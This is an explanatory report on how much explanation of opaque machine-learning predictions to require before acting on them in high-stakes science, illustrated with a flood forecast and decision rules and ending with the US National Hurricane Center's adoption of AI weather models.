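# How much explanation is enough before acting on AI predictions in high-stakes science

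## What counts as explaining a prediction, and as acting on one

Scientists, weather forecasters, doctors and regulators increasingly act on predictions from machine-learning models. Such a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer tunes until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. One kind, the neural network, is made of layers of simple units and can have millions of weights. Anyone with the code can rerun the arithmetic, but almost nobody can say in ordinary terms why the model gave the answer it did. A model like this is called opaque, or a black box.

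Anyone who uses an opaque model in high-stakes work has to decide how much explanation to require before relying on it, or what to accept instead, such as a record of accurate predictions or a check against known physics. The threshold is the least they will accept. Philosophers disagree about whether opacity matters in itself, and people who argue about the threshold often mean different things by "explaining a prediction" and "acting on a prediction".

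Suppose a town lies on a river that floods on about one day in ten during the wet season. Each evening, a neural network estimates the probability of a flood the next day from the past year's daily rainfall, temperature, snow depth and soil moisture, along with fixed features of the land such as its slope. Tonight its estimate is 70%. The town's duty officer must decide whether to evacuate, and she asks why the probability is 70%.

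### Five answers to "why 70%?"

The most complete answer would be the full mechanism, every step from the year's weather to the 70%. In one sense she could have it at once, as a printout of weights and multiplications. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare this to working out what a pseudo-random number generator will produce, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. She would want a version whose parts mean something. For instance, one group of units might keep a running total of the water held in snow, and another might release it when the temperature rises above zero. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify such features and computations, but they may not exist in a tidy form. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With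 Interpretable Machine Learning*, point to a single unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They argue that a network's weights, unlike the symbols in Newton's law of gravity, generally don't correspond to anything in the world.

An easier answer gives each input a score for its influence. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the network has only two inputs, rain and soil moisture. Its average output is 10% when neither is known, 30% when only the rain is known, 20% when only the soil moisture is known, and 70% when both are known. Adding rain first raises the output by 20 points and adding it second raises it by 50, so rain's score is the average, 35. Soil moisture adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 25. The two scores add up to 60 points, the difference between tonight's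 output and the average one. With more inputs, each score is still the input's average contribution over every possible order of adding them.

Other methods compute influence differently. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) applies integrated gradients to a neural network that predicts river flow. The method moves the inputs in 1,000 small steps from an all-zero baseline to the actual weather and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way. A different baseline would generally give rain, or any other input, a different score. For a flood model of South Florida, *The Power of Explainability in Forecast-Informed Deep Learning Models for Flood Mitigation* (2023) uses attention scores, numbers inside the network that set how heavily it weights each input, and finds that predicted water levels rely mainly on the tides. That agrees with what hydrologists expect, but Gambhir and colleagues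 caution that it remains unclear how accurately attention patterns reflect the underlying computation.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Tonight's might be that with 15 mm less rain, the output would have been 45%, below the 50% at which the town sends its alert. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) study such statements in loan and hiring decisions. They describe the usual method, in which an algorithm searches for the input closest to the real one that would change the result. Somebody has to define "close", and people disagree about whether that can be done sensibly. If a broken gauge recorded 60 mm where 20 mm fell, the counterfactual about rain would be correct about the network but would not show the officer that the gauge is broken. Huang and Grote judge counterfactuals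 an inefficient tool for finding errors in the data.

Another option is to fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and read that instead. The surrogate might be a rule that predicts a flood if more than 50 mm of rain fell in two days on soil that was already 80% saturated. LIME, a common method, builds a surrogate for a single prediction. It varies tonight's inputs many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple formula that holds for weather close to tonight's but perhaps not for any other weather.

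In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) built a much wider surrogate for a real network covering 5,203 river basins. The network's inputs are 14 daily weather and soil variables over 365 days, plus 51 fixed facts about each basin. They computed influence scores for the days of highest flow and grouped them into six patterns, with names such as "delayed snowmelt" and "convective flash flood". They then reproduced the network's output as a weighted sum of the six patterns, with weights that depend on the basin. Hydrologists score such fits on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The surrogate's median score was 0.70 against the network's outputs, while the network's median score was about 0.60 against measured river flow.

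The 0.70 concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, while the 0.60 concerns whether the model is right. A surrogate could be perfectly faithful to a network that got every flood wrong. Levinkopf and colleagues call this danger "interpretable misinformation", a plausible story attached to a systematic error. Their surrogate is also less readable than the six names suggest, because a second small neural network computes each pattern's share from the first network's internal state.

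In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the whole practice of explaining black box models because the explanations can be unfaithful to the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. A more serious problem is that a surrogate can match the model's outputs but get the reasons wrong. Her example is a criminal-risk score that depends on age and past offences but not on race. Because the three are correlated in the data, a surrogate built on race can reproduce the scores fairly well, but it wrongly presents race as the reason. In the flood town, a surrogate might use the rule "it is April" to reproduce outputs that the network computes from snow and temperature, but the rule would fail in a warm February.

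Influence scores, counterfactuals and surrogates like these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them once the model exists. The fifth answer to the officer is that the river will flood because warm rain is falling on deep snow above frozen ground, and the meltwater cannot soak in. This answer gives a physical cause, and whether it is true does not depend on what the network computes.

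### Explaining the model and explaining the river

An explanation of the model describes what the model computes or which inputs it relies on, while an explanation of the phenomenon describes what causes the event. Rudin also distinguishes how a model works from how the world works, and the two are very easily confused. Suppose that local sandbag sales are among the network's inputs and get a high influence score. The score may correctly explain the model, but nobody would conclude from it that banning sandbags would keep the river down. The same kind of inference seems reasonable when the input is soil moisture, though the score supports it no better. Freiesleben and colleagues think that researchers can use suitable methods to infer associations in the world from the model. Claims about causes need further assumptions that don't come from the model.

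Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more hopeful about getting from one to the other. They distinguish what a model has learned from how it works. A hydrologist could remove all information about snow from the data and retrain the network. If the forecasts get much worse, she knows the original network was using that information, even though she hasn't looked inside it. This gives her a hypothesis about rivers, which she still has to test like any other. Particle physicists have run equivalent tests on their own networks.

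Even when a prediction is well tested, knowing the cause helps people tell which conditions it depends on. Boge and Mosig's example is scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy issued a daily ration to all sailors. But nobody knew which conditions of the test mattered, and for more than a century afterwards the remedy kept failing in ways nobody could explain. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The identification of vitamin C in 1933 explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic supply.

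Explanations also differ in how much of the model's behavior they cover. The officer wants to know about tonight's prediction, while the agency that bought the network wants to know how it behaves over all nights. Tonight's scores can put rain far ahead of snowmelt even if snowmelt dominates over the year. Huang and Grote say that how much an explanation should cover depends on its purpose. To justify using a model at all, its operators must answer for everyone it affects, and evidence of reliability comes from the model's overall track record. A person who contests a decision needs information about that decision, which a track record does not contain.

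### Two words that authors use in opposite ways

The literature describes explaining a prediction with two words, "interpretability" and "explainability", but doesn't use them consistently. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have kept its form simple enough to read, and uses "explainable machine learning" for a black box with a second model added to account for it. Gambhir and colleagues use interpretability for a model's structure, and explainability for the link between that structure and existing scientific knowledge. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards institute's risk-management framework, nearly reverses the two, using explainability for the mechanism and interpretability for what an output means in its setting. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, distinguishes the two words but then uses them interchangeably. In an interview study, *Adoption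 of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of the 15 practitioners and researchers thought interchangeable use was fine. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the usage inconsistent.

The rest of this report therefore specifies whether an explanation is of the model or of the phenomenon. It uses "interpretability" only in the name "mechanistic interpretability" or where a source uses the word.

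### Evidence that the predictions are any good

A forecast can be wrong even when the explanation of the model is flawless, so the officer also needs validation. This means testing the model's predictions against outcomes that played no part in its training, which forecasters call verification. Levinkopf and colleagues trained on the years 2001 to 2014 and tested on 2018 to 2020. Suppose the town tests its network on 1,000 wet-season days that were not used in training, including 100 with floods. If the network triggers 120 warnings and a flood follows 80 of them, it has caught 80% of the floods, and a third of its warnings were false. The test days have to be new because a model can match past outcomes without being able to predict future ones. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a look-up table that stores every past case with its outcome, which is perfect on those cases but useless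 for predicting tomorrow.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the network gave a 70% chance of a flood on 50 days, a flood should have followed about 35 of them. If it followed only 20, the network is overconfident. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be useless, as a forecast of 10% every day would be on this river.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose a model outputs 90% and 40% on two flood days, and 60%, 30% and 10% on three dry days. There are six pairs of a flood day with a dry day, and the flood day has the higher output in all but one (40% against 60%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing every output by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but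 make the probabilities far too low. A high AUROC is therefore no reason to trust the 70% as a probability.

All of these figures come from past cases. Huang and Grote note that they are a reliable guide to future cases if the test set is large enough and the new cases come from the same distribution as the old. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. For example, if developers pave the fields upstream, the same rain runs off faster, and a network that used to predict 80 out of 100 floods might now predict only 50.

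A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but has no lasting link to the thing predicted. Suppose the network learned from many rivers, and the water agency had fitted fast-reporting gauges on those that flooded badly. Rivers with fast gauges supply 90 of the 100 flood records and 10 of the 100 dry records, so the rule "fast gauge means flood" is right 180 times out of 200. The next year, the agency fits fast gauges everywhere. The rule now predicts a flood every time, so it is right only half the time on an equal mix of flood and dry days.

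Testing on more of the old records would not have exposed this. An influence score might have, by ranking gauge type near the top. That gives even someone who cares only about accuracy a fair practical reason to look at explanations of the model. Huang and Grote report the counter-argument that explanations serve best as a sanity check and that other remedies are more efficient, such as preparing the data better or detecting inputs unlike those in training.

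### Four ways to act on the 70%

Choosing what to test next is the least demanding use of a prediction. A hydrologist with ten gauges and 500 streams installs the gauges where the network's outputs are highest. A bad pick wastes a season, but she will see the mistake in the gauge's readings, so she can reasonably ask for very little explanation. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, covers AI-derived evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality but excludes drug discovery. Placing gauges this way does hide some mistakes, because streams with low outputs never get a gauge and nobody learns of the floods the network missed there.

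The officer may use the 70% as one source among several, alongside a physics-based river model and a phone call from a farmer upstream. The other sources can catch an error, but combining them with the prediction takes some knowledge of the network. If the farmer reports frozen ground, she should raise the 70% only if the network has not already taken frozen ground into account. Rudin raises the same objection to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use for the risk of reoffending. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to add themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A list of inputs would help a lot in such cases, and it is far less than a full account of the mechanism.

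If a town acts on the prediction alone, with sirens that sound automatically whenever the output passes 50%, every error of the network reaches the town. The FDA draft defines a model's context of use as its specific role and scope in addressing a stated question, and recommends that the work of establishing the model's credibility be in proportion to its risk. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarizes that risk as a combination of the model's influence relative to other evidence and the consequences of a wrong decision. The same 70% prediction has modest influence in the officer's meeting, but it is enough by itself to set off the siren. The siren therefore needs more evidence, but not necessarily more explanation. The town may care mostly about missed floods, false alarms and performance in extreme storms, which validation measures directly if the records contain enough such storms.

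Publishing a prediction as a finding can require the most explanation, even though it may endanger nobody. If the hydrologist publishes a map of rivers likely to flood, readers can check it against later floods. If she cites soil temperature's high influence score as evidence that thawing soil now causes the region's floods, the model's accuracy cannot establish that claim, and she needs to explain the phenomenon. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine discovery requires both an understanding of the model's structure and a link to existing knowledge. A network that only speeds up a known calculation can stay largely opaque, provided that people have checked where it reproduces the original and where it fails. The amount of explanation needed therefore depends on the stakes, on whether a later check will catch a mistake, and on what the person acting claims to know.

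Gambhir and colleagues advise deciding in advance what an explanation would change, whatever it is used for. Before seeing any scores, the officer could decide to set aside any forecast in which gauge type is among the three strongest inputs. Without such a rule, the officer would find a list headed by rain reassuring and a list headed by gauge type interesting, and would sound the sirens in both cases.

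## Whether an explanation should be required at all

The duty officer could act on the network's test record alone, or she could refuse to use any network that she cannot interpret. Both policies have serious defenders, most of whom have medicine or criminal justice in mind. Much of their disagreement is about how much accuracy people lose by insisting on explanations, and whether the explanations they get are useful.

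### Readable models wherever they do as well

Rudin disputes the usual defense of opaque models, that they predict better than simple ones. She calls it a myth, at least for data in which each entry already means something, such as a person's age or number of arrests. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid using records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped far more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

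COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts, is her main example of needless opacity. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offenses, and anyone with more than three past offenses. COMPAS's long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, most people's scores will rest on at least one wrong entry, and a defendant who can't see the calculation is unlikely to find it.

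Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker requirement would allow the black box but make its maker report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either requirement would force someone to try building an interpretable model. Companies have little reason to do that now, since they can't charge for a model made of, say, three rules that anyone can copy.

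The best reply is that some data are unlike court records. Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that simple models often do as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful entries. But a medical image or a gene sequence has a huge number of inputs, so limiting the model's complexity may reduce accuracy. Rudin thinks that designers can build some interpretability even into image models without losing accuracy, and she wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Buijsman, in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), cites four later comparisons that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

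Even so, her proposed ban applies only where an equally good readable model exists, so it doesn't cover a weather or protein model that no readable model can match.

### Testing models the way doctors test drugs

Medicine offers a precedent for acting without a full explanation. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Stanford medical professor Nigam Shah points out that doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs and that nobody fully knows how most of them work. Doctors use them because randomized trials found a benefit. Shah thinks "judicious testing should be enough" for AI models too.

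One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. If nine of its last ten predictions of death within 24 hours were right, that record is all a doctor needs to decide to call the family in time. But if she is correctly told that the model relies on priests' visits, she may well discard it because the visits don't cause the deaths, and she would then lose a useful warning.

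The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019. According to Buijsman's summary, London sees no justification for putting explainability before accuracy in fields where people know little about the underlying causes, because lower accuracy leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests for patients. The history of surgery also suggests that a good explanation can delay the testing of a treatment. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscle beneath it, on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that women lived as long after smaller operations.

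A new drug, though, normally has to pass clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it. Babic and colleagues found in 2021 that most AI-based medical devices had reached the US market by a route that requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Anyone who defends an opaque model by pointing to aspirin should ask for trials as well, as Babic and colleagues do, at least for higher-risk devices. Shah makes an exception for models that automatically deny people loans, bail, housing or job interviews, where he wants the law to require a causal explanation.

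### What else reliability can rest on

A test record covers past cases, so relying on it for the next one needs some justification. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek asked what could justify this for computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process essentially opaque, meaning that people are by their nature unable to know everything in it that bears on its result (definition quoted in Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*).

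Durán and Formanek borrow their answer from Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman's own illustration is an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, today's good cup makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, and the drinker doesn't need to know what goes on inside. Their version for computers, computational reliabilism, names four sources of reliability:

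- verification that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation of its results against measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree
- the record of successes and failures of the techniques used
- expert judgment about the assumptions and about which results are believable

Their example of robustness is two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into a grid of cells linked by travel. The predicted dates of the peak were close, but the grid model predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be infected. Its makers traced this difference to the assumption that people mix evenly. An official could reasonably trust the date of the peak more than the number of cases, without following either program step by step.

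Researchers must be able to say why each source of reliability, such as a verification method, is itself reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they don't know where this chain of reasons ends, and they can't measure how much reliability each source adds. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates the view as a modest claim that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn.

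*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and uses a notorious example to show that the theory requires more than accuracy. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUROC was 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original score did not come from memorizing noise. Durán holds that the network's output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurately it sorts the photographs.

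That seems right, but it makes computational reliabilism less of an alternative to explanation than it first appears. The reason to reject the face classifier is what people already know about the phenomenon, in this case faces and crime. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan attributes the whole problem to "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. A network that classifies skin lesions may be just as opaque as one that classifies faces, but dermatologists already had good evidence that a lesion's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous. Seeing every computation in the face network would not provide the corresponding evidence about crime.

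Sullivan asks how far scientists can understand the world through a model. The duty officer may not care about that tonight, but she should still care whether the model relies on patterns with a known connection to flooding, because a pattern without one may no longer hold next year.

### Who answers for an opaque result

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks that science needs people who can answer for its results, as well as reliable methods. Scientists constantly use results they have not checked, and they can do so rationally because some other scientist can answer for them. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) quotes her argument at length to dispute it. When researchers sort data into classes, she says, somebody must be able to describe the basis of the sorting on request and explain the criteria applied to an individual case. If an opaque network sorts a million patient notes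 into "in severe pain" and "not in severe pain", nobody can say where it drew the line, even though where to draw it is partly a value judgment. On her view, nobody can therefore take informed responsibility for the result, and other scientists have no rational ground for trusting it.

Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to features of the scan, describe her training on thousands of earlier scans and cite her record of accuracy, but she can't be sure that those features led to her diagnosis. If her account is good enough, we can give much the same account of a network by providing a map of influential features, a description of its training and an accuracy record. If it isn't, Koskinen's standard also rules out trusting human scientists.

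This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a complete account of the inner process, but a weaker reply to someone who asks for criteria. A radiologist can state a rule that her colleagues may adopt or reject, whereas a map of influential pixels only shows where the network's output is sensitive. Rudin reproduces two such maps for the same photograph of a dog. The map for the answer "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

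Koskinen took Peters to be saying that a verified record of reliability is enough, but Peters denies this. He also wants explanations that are sufficiently faithful, and he wants developers to check them by several methods, for example by hiding the features that an explanation highlights and seeing whether the model's performance drops. Peters treats trust as a matter of degree, and Ratti treats scientists' control over their methods the same way. That control grows as scientists become better able to check a method against the standards of their field and to trace how it reached a result. Psychiatrists can more easily follow what happens to measurements they chose themselves, such as the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, than what happens to features that a network constructs from the raw image. Ratti still rejects Humphreys's pessimism, because scientists keep control over other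 parts of the work.

The dispute doesn't arise when a network only suggests an idea that people then justify by other means. Eamon Duede makes this argument in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), relying on an old distinction between how scientists come upon an idea and how they justify it. In 2021, for instance, mathematicians trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from several others, and used influence scores to see which of the others seemed to matter. Their first conjecture was false, but they proved a corrected one. The proof doesn't use the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem. By contrast, an officer deciding whether to order an evacuation has no proof to wait for, and the network's output is a large part of her justification.

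### Whether the available explanations would help

People who want an explanation of a black-box model will usually get a post-hoc one, and Babic and colleagues doubt that it will give them what they were after. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because the user feels that she understands the model better, though the reasons she has read may not be what produced the model's output. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a quite different explanation. After an accident, an investigator may have to piece together several of these approximate explanations, one for each component of the system, and they can obscure the source of the mistake.

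A plausible explanation can also make people less careful. In a Microsoft Research experiment described by Stanford HAI, participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. When an apartment was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, participants who could see the model's calculation were more likely to accept its price than those who could not.

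Babic and colleagues would have regulators look at how a device performs when its intended users operate it, instead of looking at explanations. They would also let users change the inputs and see how the outputs change, which gives users some sense of how the model behaves without claiming to explain why it produces those outputs. They do not object to researchers using post-hoc explanations to generate hypotheses for testing.

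Buijsman argues that the defenders of accuracy, who care about outcomes, have overlooked that outcomes depend on what a person does with the model's output. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, because the better system led them to put in less effort.

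Good explanations ought to help people see when to disagree with an AI's prediction, but there is little evidence that they do. Most of the studies Buijsman cites found that influence scores and counterfactuals improved decisions little or not at all. He points out that participants in these studies understood the system no better afterwards, and infers that they had never received a real explanation. He may be right, but then his case rests on a handful of experiments with explanations tailored to the task, and the later experiments on clinicians give no reason to assume the benefit.

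His practical advice, which is easier to accept, is that people should be able to explain the decision even if they can't explain the model. He says they can often arrange this by giving the model a different job. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run next, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results. A health insurer pays claims automatically if a model scores them highly enough, and sends the rest to an employee who judges them without the model's help. An employee can therefore give reasons for every rejected claim. This works less well for the flood town, where no employee can work out tomorrow's river level without a model.

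### The cost of error and the evidence needed

Scientists had to decide how much evidence was enough long before neural networks. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

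Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that scientists make the same judgment long before they reach a final conclusion. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumors. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumor raises the risk of regulating a chemical too strictly, and counting it as healthy raises the risk of poisoning people.

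Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. But Rudner had already pointed out that somebody has to accept the probability. The network's 70% also depends on choices of this kind, such as how high the water had to rise before a day in the training data counted as a flood.

Some people in medical ethics hold that the amount of explanation required should rise with an intervention's risk, its invasiveness and how hard it is to reverse. Peters similarly says that how faithful an explanation scientists need may depend on the stakes. Critics answer that the amount required should depend on what the tool is supposed to let people know, so even a low-risk tool may need a lot of explanation. Another difficulty is that high stakes don't make an explanation any better at finding faults.

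### When to act, and when to study the model first

Take a single prediction with probability p. Let b be the gain from acting when the event happens, and c the cost of acting when it doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. The expected value of acting is p·b − (1−p)·c, which is positive when

p > c/(b+c).

If evacuating before a flood saves 9 units and a needless evacuation loses 1, the officer should evacuate at any probability above 10%. Tonight's 70% is far above that, and evacuating would be right even if the network were so overconfident that floods followed only 40% of such forecasts. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the same overconfidence would lead her to the wrong decision. This calculation requires a probability that is about right, but no explanation of the forecast.

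The second rule concerns the model as a whole, and both the rule and its numbers are this reference's own illustration. Suppose there is a chance q that the model has a hidden fault, one that testing has missed. Using a faulty model causes a loss L, and using a sound one brings a benefit B. The agency can first study the model, which costs D in delay. The study finds a fault, if there is one, with probability s, and raises a false alarm about a sound model with probability f. After any alarm the agency does not use the model. Then the expected values are:

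- acting now: (1−q)·B − q·L
- studying first: (1−q)·(1−f)·B − q·(1−s)·L − D

Subtracting the first from the second shows that studying is better when

q·s·L > (1−q)·f·B + D.

The left side is the expected loss that the study would prevent. The right side is the expected benefit that would be lost to false alarms, plus the delay.

Let q = 0.1, L = 100, B = 20, f = 0.1 and D = 2. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 + 2 = 3.8. If the study catches half of all faults (s = 0.5), the left side is 5, so the agency should study first. If it catches 30%, the left side is 3, so the agency should act now, even though the stakes are the same.

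Much of the debate is about the size of these quantities. A readable model raises s, and Rudin thinks it has few drawbacks. Babic and colleagues in effect expect a low s from post-hoc explanations, and the doctor who discards a good model because of the priest is an example of f. Where people know little about causes, as London says of medicine, they will struggle to tell a fault from a pattern that is strange but sound, which lowers s and raises f. Better testing lowers q. At q = 0.02, the right side is 3.96 and the left side can't exceed 2, so even a perfect study wouldn't be worthwhile.

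Higher stakes don't always favor studying first and then acting, either. With L = 300 and s = 0.5, studying first is much better than acting now, but its expected value is −0.8. The agency would do better not to use the model at all, unless it could find a study that catches more than about 53% of faults.

These numbers are probably more exact than anyone's knowledge. For an opaque model, q is largely a guess, so an agency would benefit from trying several values. The rule also assumes that nothing more can be done after an alarm, but a team that finds a fault can sometimes repair it, which makes studying more valuable than the formula implies. The study could also be another round of validation, which may catch more faults than looking inside the model would for the same delay.

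The rules leave out fairness, because they add up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. Babic and colleagues imagine using a model that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. They would choose an interpretable model for this, even if it were less accurate, so that everyone knows in advance how the choice will be made. The rules also leave out the right to contest a decision. Buijsman draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanation on people's need to speak up for their own interests and get mistakes corrected. A patient denied dialysis because of the model's prediction has a claim to an explanation on these grounds, even if the model is sound and no study of it would have been worth the delay.

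## Hurricane forecasts accepted on their record

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and coastal officials rely on its forecasts when they decide whether to evacuate. In 2025 it began using AI models in its live forecasts, although nobody could tell its forecasters exactly why a model predicted, for example, that a storm would turn north. The forecasters accepted the models largely because they could compare hundreds of predictions with what the storms did.

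### Two ways to predict the weather

A traditional weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations that govern how air, heat and moisture move. This takes hours on a supercomputer. A learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but uses a neural network instead of solving the equations. Its developers train the network on decades of past weather until it can predict what usually follows a given pattern of pressure, wind and temperature. Once trained, the model produces a forecast in minutes.

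Google DeepMind's hurricane model takes its starting conditions from ECMWF, the European weather centre, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Florida television station Local 10. It was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather back to 1940 and an archive of past hurricanes. Physics-based models help produce such reconstructions, so the learned models still depend on them. DeepMind's model is an ensemble, meaning it makes many forecasts at once from slightly different starting conditions. NHC usually compares the average of these runs with other forecasts.

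### From experiment to live forecasts

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as years of learning about the new models and building trust in them. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) worked with Google DeepMind on the hurricane model, and tested AI tools with its partners before using any for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to consult the AI models alongside the older ones. The older methods had set a high standard, since NHC's track forecasts for the 2024 Atlantic season were its most accurate ever at every lead time (the number of hours ahead), as Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season*.

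Hurricane Melissa, the most important storm of 2025, struck Jamaica on 28 October. While it was still a tropical storm, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center noted that its lopsided structure made much strengthening unlikely over the next day. But they expected the winds disrupting it to weaken soon, the sea was very warm, and all 50 runs of DeepMind's model showed a major hurricane. They used both the AI output and their own physical reasoning to predict rapid strengthening between 36 and 72 hours ahead.

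In another forecast, National Hurricane Center staff put the track toward the eastern side of the models' range because the AI models on that side had given the best track guidance of the season so far. Once Melissa was a hurricane, their track was roughly a blend of DeepMind's forecast and HCCA, which combines several models and corrects for their past errors. They expected winds to peak at 140 knots. Winds reached that speed in 48 of DeepMind's 50 runs, and a physics-based hurricane model also showed Melissa making landfall in category 5, the highest category.

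According to *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), four days before Hurricane Melissa's landfall, NHC predicted a path over western Jamaica that was off by only about 11 nautical miles (20 km). Almost three days ahead, it predicted that Melissa would make landfall at category 5, the first time it had forecast that strength for a storm that was only category 1 at the time. NHC's intensity forecasts for Melissa were better than every model's at nearly every lead time.

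ECMWF had run a similar trial of its own learned model, AIFS, running it four times a day from October 2023 and publishing the forecasts. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF (2025) made it operational alongside the physics-based model, reporting gains of up to 20% on cyclone tracks. ECMWF (2025) added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts in July. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a new version, released in August, which corrected a fault in the precipitation forecasts that sixteen months of public testing had not revealed.

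NOAA, NHC's parent agency, launched its own global AI models on 17 December 2025. The single-forecast version uses up to 99.7% less computing than its traditional counterpart and has much smaller cyclone-track errors at longer lead times, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). NOAA also combined an AI ensemble with a physics-based one, and the combination consistently outperformed either ensemble alone in initial tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

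### Measuring error and skill

After each season, NHC reconstructs where every storm was and how strong its winds were, then compares the forecasts with that record. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's center, and intensity error is the difference between predicted and actual maximum wind speed.

An average error is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the storms were. NHC therefore also calculates what a very simple method would have predicted. For tracks, this method uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. A forecast's skill is its percentage improvement on that baseline:

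skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

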